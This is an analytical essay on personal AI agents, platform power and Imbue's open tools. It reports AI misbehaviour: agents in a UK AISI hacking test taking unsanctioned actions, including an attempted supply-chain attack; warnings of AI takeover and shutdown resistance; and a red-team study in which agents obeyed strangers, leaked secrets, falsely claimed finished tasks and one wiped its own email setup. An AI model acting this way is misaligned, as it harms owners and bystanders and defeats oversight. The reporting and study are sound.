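The academics Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) independently made a similar case in the same month as Qiu's essay. Their position paper for the machine learning conference ICML, *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, distinguishes intermediaries who represent one side, as a lawyer does, from those who go back and forth between two, as a matchmaker does. Today's platforms are the second kind, but they act in their own interest and also set the terms on which the two sides can meet. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar expect the first successful agents to work in the same way and call them platform agents. An agent advocate would act only for its user, more like a lawyer, and might run on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud.

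They expect platform agents to be worse than platforms. A targeted advertisement relies on statistics about millions of people and usually has little effect on any one of them. An agent would know its user as well as a close friend does, and could choose when to try to persuade them and which argument to use.

Kapoor and colleagues differ from Qiu on who will build agents. They assume that "few users will build their own agents" and expect small companies to build advocates for them. The difference is smaller than it seems, because Qiu had said in February that many people would probably go on using software made by others, "and that's okay". Relying on small companies would still leave users exposed to the profit motive that biases platform agents, as Kapoor and colleagues concede. A company that makes advocates might start out loyal to users and change direction later, and these risks apply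 to Imbue as much as to any other company.

They also go further than Imbue did on what lies underneath the software.

| What Ana's feed needs | Who controls it | Remedy from Qiu and Boulos in 2025 | Remedy from Kapoor and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working code | Ana, with a coding agent | Better tools for making software | Small companies that build advocates |
| Her data | The platform | A right of access | Rules on data portability |
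| Permission to connect | The platform | No discrimination between tools | Regulators stop platforms blocking agents |
| A capable model | An AI company | No specific proposal in the essay | Open models, including publicly funded ones |
| Computing power | Mostly large companies | Qiu wondered about sharing chips more fairly | Affordable public access |

The authors call closed models too fragile a foundation for advocates, because the company behind a model can change its strategy. They are nearly as wary of relying on the open models of 2025, because Meta and Google would not welcome agents that used their models to draw revenue away from them, and Chinese developers ultimately answer to the Communist Party. So they want democracies to fund a public alternative.

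Ana's feed does poorly by the standard Qiu applied to OpenAI if it calls a commercial model. Part of the feed then runs on the model company's servers, under its rules and for its fees, and the company can see what she reads. Ana then depends on two companies instead of one, though the model company is easier to leave than the platform. Her friends aren't tied to a particular model, and her rules are a page of English that another model could follow. Building her own software therefore shifts some power to her, provided that several good models compete and the platform has to let her in. Making software cheaper to write doesn't guarantee either condition, and the laws Boulos supports would address only the second.

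### Power over people, and power over AI

All of this assumes that an agent does what somebody wants, and that the open question is whose wishes it follows. Boulos made that assumption explicit. He thought the AI safety community had done "a great disservice" by talking so much about runaway systems, which he called an "incredibly low probability event". He argued that companies spend millions on a system so that it will serve its owner's purpose, not so that they can give up control of it. His grimmest example was war, where AI systems already select targets because people designed them to.

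Events in 2026 have made this much harder to maintain. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing agents' hacking skills with open internet access and some safety filters off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organizations. Willison quotes the technical paper, which counts 19 such instances across 122 attempts. The attempts failed, and the institute knows of no harm. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried a supply-chain attack on a real software project, which means getting malicious code into software that others rely on. AISI published a study in October of why it did so.

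The agent was still working on the task the institute had set, so this wasn't a rebellion, and the testers had deliberately created permissive conditions. It is also unclear how far the model recognized that its targets were real. But the institute ran the agent, chose its goal and didn't want it to attack strangers. The testers were in charge of the system but didn't control its methods, and Ana would have had no more control than they did.

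Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training models on human feedback and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, expects far worse. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he opened his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. He meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and people who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as one person facing the US military. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who hosts the lectures, was also alarmed. These are expert judgments about a risk that nobody can measure directly. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. If he is right, distributing ownership of such systems more fairly would mostly mean that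 more people own systems they can't control.

Qiu's position was broader than Boulos's. She grouped AI takeover with terrorism and authoritarian government because in each case a dangerous actor gains power. On this reading, power is the core challenge almost by definition, since a takeover transfers power to machines, but the definition doesn't help anyone choose what to do. For this category, Qiu suggested safety research and checks on who gets access to AI, neither of which resembles helping people write their own software.

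The two concerns sometimes call for opposite policies. Christiano wants the laboratories to pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Kapoor and colleagues want capable models that anyone can download. They acknowledge that agent loyalty is "far from solved", and suggest credentials for agents and defensive agents that intercept dangerous ones. Those measures might handle a misbehaving shopping assistant, but they seem inadequate against the systems Christiano describes.

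Elsewhere the concerns support each other. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports Christiano's point that an AI resisting shutdown could exploit the public's uncertainty about whether an AI had caused the trouble or a government or company was abusing AI. Boulos wants people to be able to see what digital systems do and on whose behalf, which would help here too. If researchers do learn to control very capable AI, Qiu's question becomes more pressing, because a few companies would then own powerful, obedient AI.

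People could also lose power without a takeover. In an interview posted by Wilbin, David Duvenaud discusses "gradual disempowerment", in which AI takes over human work and people lose influence as a result. He compares people in that position to English aristocrats, who owned the land while industry created wealth that mostly went to others. Qiu had similarly told Boulos that governments treat people well partly because they depend on their taxes, and that states funded by oil have less reason to. She wanted people eventually to own AI that earns a living for them, and hoped that tools that keep workers useful would meanwhile give the law time to catch up. She doubted that AI would automate every job within ten years and thought fifty more plausible, compared with the three years in Christiano's warning.

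## 2026: agent capture and open alternatives

Albrecht began 2026 by telling Imbue's staff that he and Qiu had become disillusioned with the company. Imbue published the talk on 30 January as *A more radical Imbue*. Throughout 2025, new models had kept making the team's ideas look old, and everyone worried whether a research company could make something people would use. So the founders pushed the staff to finish Sculptor, an app for running several coding agents at once. It came out in early October and did better than they had expected, with some people using it week after week despite its bugs. But Imbue now had feature roadmaps and performance metrics, and its Friday gatherings were less fun than before. Over the winter break, Albrecht and Qiu each concluded that the company had lost its way.

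The purpose they had lost sight of was to "increase human agency in the world", which for Albrecht means giving people more ability to shape their own lives. He decided to start with the staff. Anyone could propose a project, and whoever led it would make or delegate every decision about it. In March Imbue wrote that it had gone from one product to a dozen projects in a year, with a team of the same size. Imbue's page on Product Hunt, a site where companies announce new products, lists seven tools launched between 6 March and 28 April.

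Most of Albrecht's reasons for the change were about morale and speed. The change matters for safety in one way: outsiders can read or replace a small open tool more easily than a large product. But a company can also abandon a small tool more easily, and its users need someone to keep maintaining it.

At a philosophy evening in Imbue's office that spring, Qiu said the mission was "to make tech serve humans". She expected agents to begin making decisions for people and representing them by about the end of the year, so Imbue aimed to raise the share of people who can use agents "fully aligned to them", which they own and which express their values. Qiu used "aligned" mainly to mean that no company's interests come between the agent and its user, so an agent can be aligned in this sense and still do something its user didn't want.

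### Agent capture

In June 2026 Qiu gave the name "agent capture" to the problem of users who can't leave their AI agent. Suppose Ana lets the agent that booked her flight also handle her email and calendar. After a year it has learned whom she always answers and which invitations she turns down, and it sends out her monthly invoices. This context makes the agent useful but also hard to leave, since a new one would have to learn everything again. The provider then blocks rival tools from reaching her history or taking over her routines. It exploits her only after that, perhaps by raising the price or recommending hotels that pay it a commission.

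If this account is right, a provider's good behavior early on is little evidence of how it will behave later, because it has reason to treat Ana well until she can't easily leave. A law that only punished mistreatment would also come too late to help her leave. She needs protection before the provider closes access, while she still has nothing to complain about.

The argument depends heavily on how hard it is to switch agents. An agent doesn't tie Ana to her friends as a social network does, and the context it has built up can be very easy to move. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal agents, keeps an agent's memory, personality and instructions in ordinary text files. Another model could read those files. A capable new agent could also go through Ana's old email and work out much of what the previous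 one knew. But her provider might keep the memory on its own servers, and her email company might refuse to let a rival agent in. Capture is therefore technically avoidable, but whether Ana avoids it depends on who holds the files and accounts.

Qiu names two kinds of software that would help. Honest software is transparent, changeable and accountable to its user. Punk software works against closed platforms by keeping data portable and making lock-in difficult. It is for users whose provider has chosen not to make its own software honest.

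The legal counterpart is a fiduciary duty, which requires a lawyer or trustee to put a client's interests ahead of their own. An agent provider with this duty could not take a secret commission on Ana's hotel. But it may be hard to say who owes the duty, because several companies can supply one agent. If Ana runs an open tool on a commercial model and the model favors the wrong hotel, the tool's developers can truthfully say they didn't write the recommendation, and the model's developer can reply that Ana was never its client.

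Qiu discussed trust on 3 June 2026 on *Possible*, a podcast that LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman hosts with Aria Finger. The hosts billed the episode as being about agents that are "systemically trustworthy, not just convincingly so", and about a future that may depend as much on "moral invention" as on technology. A systemically trustworthy agent presumably gives its user grounds for trust that don't depend on how convincing it seems, such as code that other people can inspect or a duty that a court can enforce. A fiduciary duty for agents would be a fair example of moral invention, since people devised fiduciary duties for relationships where one side has to rely on the other.

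### Open tools and closed models

Imbue has tried to put these ideas into practice with several tools. Sculptor is for programmers, and Bouncer removes unwanted posts from a Twitter feed. Latchkey lets an agent use somebody's online accounts without handling the passwords. Studio, which is still in beta testing, builds apps for people who don't write code.

| Tool | What a user can inspect or change | Model it relies on |
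|---|---|---|
| Sculptor | The code, the plugins and the program that runs the agents | Claude, on a paid plan; others through an experimental setting |
| Bouncer | The filters, every hidden post with the reason for hiding it, and the choice of model | By default an open model on Imbue's servers; optionally closed models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, or small open ones in the browser |
| Latchkey | The code, the stored logins and the rules on what agents may do | None of its own; it works with any agent that can run commands |
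| Studio | The apps it builds and the permissions for each connected service | Not named on the product page |

Albrecht, posting as thejash in *Show HN*, introduced Sculptor in autumn 2025 as an interface for Claude Code, Anthropic's closed coding agent. The headline of the original documentation, Imbue's *Welcome*, was "Run parallel Claudes safely in containers". A container is a sealed-off environment on the user's computer. Albrecht mentioned that Claude Code could delete a person's home directory, and an agent in a container would delete only what was inside it.

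By the end of May 2026, Imbue was describing Sculptor as open source. It now has the MIT license, which lets anybody copy and change the code, and it runs on the user's own computer. On its *Sculptor* page, Imbue advertises it as working with "any model, any provider", but says further down that users need a paid Claude subscription and that other providers are available through Pi, another open coding agent, in the experimental settings. Imbue also says that users' data "never leaves your machine". This can't be literally true for Claude users, because Anthropic's servers have to receive the code that the model works on.

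Open code gives such a user partial control. A programmer can see what Sculptor sends to the model and which commands it runs in response, and can change both. Anthropic still controls Claude, and the remedy, as with Ana's feed, is to switch models, which is easier when the surrounding program is open. The experimental setting may therefore do more for users' independence than the license does.

Imbue's experience suggests that the closed part will grow. An engineer who built the first prototypes with Albrecht describes them in Imbue's *Bitter lessons we learned from building an open-source coding agent* (2026). The main lesson is that what developers build around a model tends to become unnecessary as the model improves. Crafty, an early tool, helped GPT models with simple jobs such as fixing faults flagged by an automatic code checker. The models could soon do these jobs alone, which made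 Crafty useless.

In its successor, Blackberry, users described a new feature as a nested list of small changes, each with its own goal. If they edited an early step, the later ones adjusted to match. This was close to the readable, editable plan that Imbue had wanted for its agents in 2023, but the team dropped the tool because models had become good at writing plans themselves and other people found it hard to understand. If models keep taking over tasks like planning, more of the work will move from code that users can open and change to a model they can't open. Users can still ask the model for its plan, but the software no longer requires the model to follow it.

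Imbue has also given conflicting accounts of how Sculptor isolates its agents. In the November history, Imbue says that each agent runs in its own container and so can't wreck the user's setup. On the product page, the company instead describes a worktree, a separate working copy of a project's files. Worktrees keep agents from overwriting each other's code, but they don't by themselves stop a command that deletes files elsewhere on the computer, which was the danger Albrecht had raised at the launch. Because the code is open, a programmer can check which description is right, though most other people would have to ask one.

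### Filtering a feed and lending a login

Bouncer is much like the feed that Ana made for herself, except that she can install it in a minute. Its developer, Millan Philipose, stopped using Twitter's recommendations because he found his feed unpleasant, but then missed the local events and political news they had led him to. In Imbue's *Bouncer* (2026), he explains that a user types in what she doesn't want to see, which can be a topic or a tone such as "arrogance". As each post appears on the page, the browser extension sends it to a language model. The model returns any matching category and a reason, and the extension hides the post if there is a match.

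Bouncer works on the page Ana already has open, so Twitter doesn't have to share its data. Twitter still chooses which posts to show, and Bouncer can only hide them. If it hides her cousin's jokes, she can open the list of hidden posts, read the reason and change the filter. The stated reason may leave out what drove the model's answer, as Anthropic's researchers found with written reasoning in 2025. That matters little here because she can read the post and judge for herself, but few of an agent's decisions are this easy to check.

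Philipose also says Twitter's algorithm will detect after a day or two which posts Ana no longer looks at, and will show her fewer of them. He gives no measurements. If he is right, Ana gets a better feed and Twitter gets a more accurate record of her tastes, which is odd for a tool meant for fighting back against the platform.

By default, Bouncer runs Gemma 4, an open Google model, on Imbue's servers, so Imbue receives the posts. Users can instead choose a smaller model that runs in the browser, if their browser and computer can handle it. According to Imbue's *Bouncer* documentation, this option sends no data out. Imbue is working on running the larger model on ordinary laptops and phones, which would let people use it without Imbue's data center.

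Latchkey deals with a more dangerous kind of access. Ana logs in to Gmail once, in a browser window, and Latchkey encrypts her credentials and stores them on her machine. When her agent wants to look up a booking, it sends the request through Latchkey, which adds the credentials, so the agent never needs them in its instructions. Imbue's *Overview* presents this as a matter of "software freedom", because many existing connectors work only with certain agents or cost extra, while Latchkey doesn't tie the user to any vendor.

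Ana can also write optional rules for Latchkey, for example that agents may read her mail but not send any. The rules cover only requests that go through Latchkey, so an agent with its own internet connection could read her mail under a read-only rule and then post it somewhere else with an ordinary web request. The tool's README, *latchkey* (hynek-urban, 2026), warns that agents "will be able to perform most of the actions you can", and that some services' terms may forbid automated access.

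### What happened when strangers talked to the agents

Shapira and colleagues tested agents with this kind of access in February 2026. They set up six OpenClaw agents, each with an owner, a separate virtual machine, an email account and a place on a Discord chat server. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, an open model, and two on Claude Opus 4.6, a closed one. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to break them.

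They found at least ten significant security breaches. Agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, gave away sensitive information, and fell for impostors. Some passed unsafe practices on to other agents. Several told people they had finished a task when the computer's state showed they hadn't.

In one case, a researcher, Natalie, asked an agent, Ash, to keep a made-up password secret. Ash agreed but then revealed that a secret existed, and Natalie asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting email. When she kept pressing, it proposed resetting its whole email setup, which it called the "nuclear" option. Natalie approved, and approved again when Ash double-checked. Ash then carried out the reset and lost access to its mail. It had been careful to ask for confirmation, but it should have asked its owner, who was not Natalie.

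Ash had nearly everything that Imbue wants an agent to have. The framework was open source, the model's weights were public, and the owner controlled the machine and could edit the agent's instructions. Yet Ash did not stay loyal to him for even two weeks. He could not have predicted what Ash would do by reading all of OpenClaw's code, because that depended on the model and on what strangers said to it. Latchkey's rules would not have helped much either, because they govern requests to online services and Ash reset a program on its own machine.

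The researchers made the attacks easier by giving the agents unrestricted control of their machines and letting strangers talk to them, which OpenClaw's own security advice warns against. They were also looking for examples of failure and didn't estimate how often failures happen, so the study can't show whether open agents are safer or less safe than closed ones. But any agent that answers its owner's email will get messages from strangers, regardless of who made it.

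For an ordinary user, the agent's own report is poor evidence of what it did, and the source code is evidence only for people who can read it. Limits on what the agent can do are easier to check. In Imbue's *Studio*, connecting an account gives an agent no access at first. The user turns on each permission separately, so an agent that reads her calendar can't send email unless she allows that too, and she can withdraw a permission at any time. This is probably the most useful safety feature in any of the four tools, and it doesn't require anyone to understand the model. It protects her less as she grants more permissions, because each one that makes the agent more helpful also gives an attacker more to exploit.

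### Loyalty to one person

Qiu wants agents to serve their users' interests fully, "not the interests of others". But an agent could harm other people by doing exactly what its user wants. A recruiter quoted on Studio's product page built a tool that takes the LinkedIn profiles and email addresses of people who attended events and adds them to a recruiting database. The attendees may have agreed to this. If they didn't, they needed protection from an agent that was doing what its user wanted.

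Latchkey creates a similar problem. After a browser login, the agent acts as the user without any formal delegation, so a colleague who gets a Slack message from Ana's account may not know whether she or her agent wrote it. Kapoor and colleagues suggested in 2025 that agents carry their own credentials. That would help the colleague, but it would also help Slack recognize and block agents, which Imbue is trying to prevent. A right of access like the one Boulos proposes could ease the conflict, because agents would have less reason to pass as their owners if platforms had to admit them.

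A fiduciary's duty to a client has limits. A lawyer, for example, must put the client first but may not help with a fraud or lie to the court. An agent's duty to its user would need similar exceptions, and somebody would have to enforce them. Closed providers can do this more easily because they can refuse a request or cut off an abusive customer, while the owner of an open tool can delete a restriction from the code. Sculptor's dependence on Claude therefore gives outsiders some protection, but it also weakens the user's control.

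Imbue's closest answer is Qiu's 2025 call for laws against agents that manipulate other people. The company has not built an equivalent protection into its tools. Their permissions protect owners from their own agents, but everyone else has to rely on the owners' good sense.

### Imbue as a provider

By autumn 2026 Imbue had a main product again, Studio. Albrecht published an essay called *Personal Computing 2.0* on 1 October, according to Imbue's list of posts, and the company now presents Studio as a way to "reimagine your personal computer". It lists Sculptor and Bouncer below Studio as coming "from the lab". Studio combines data from services such as Gmail, Slack and Notion, builds apps on top of it, and lets people share them with friends and colleagues. Qiu says an email tool she made with Studio cut her inbox from 3,700 messages to 40.

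This is also how agent capture begins. Studio gathers context and workflows, and someone whose whole team shares its apps would find it hard to leave. Imbue says it doesn't view or use customers' data, except for some usage data that people on one plan agree to share. But by Qiu's own account, a provider's good conduct while it is still looking for users proves very little, and Imbue has investors to satisfy.

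The better safeguard is that people can run Studio on their own machines instead of in Imbue's cloud. Those who do would be in a much stronger position than cloud users if Imbue raised its prices or changed its policies. Imbue advertises the cloud version as convenient because apps keep running when the user closes her laptop. Most people will probably choose it for that reason, and they will have to rely on Imbue's promises.
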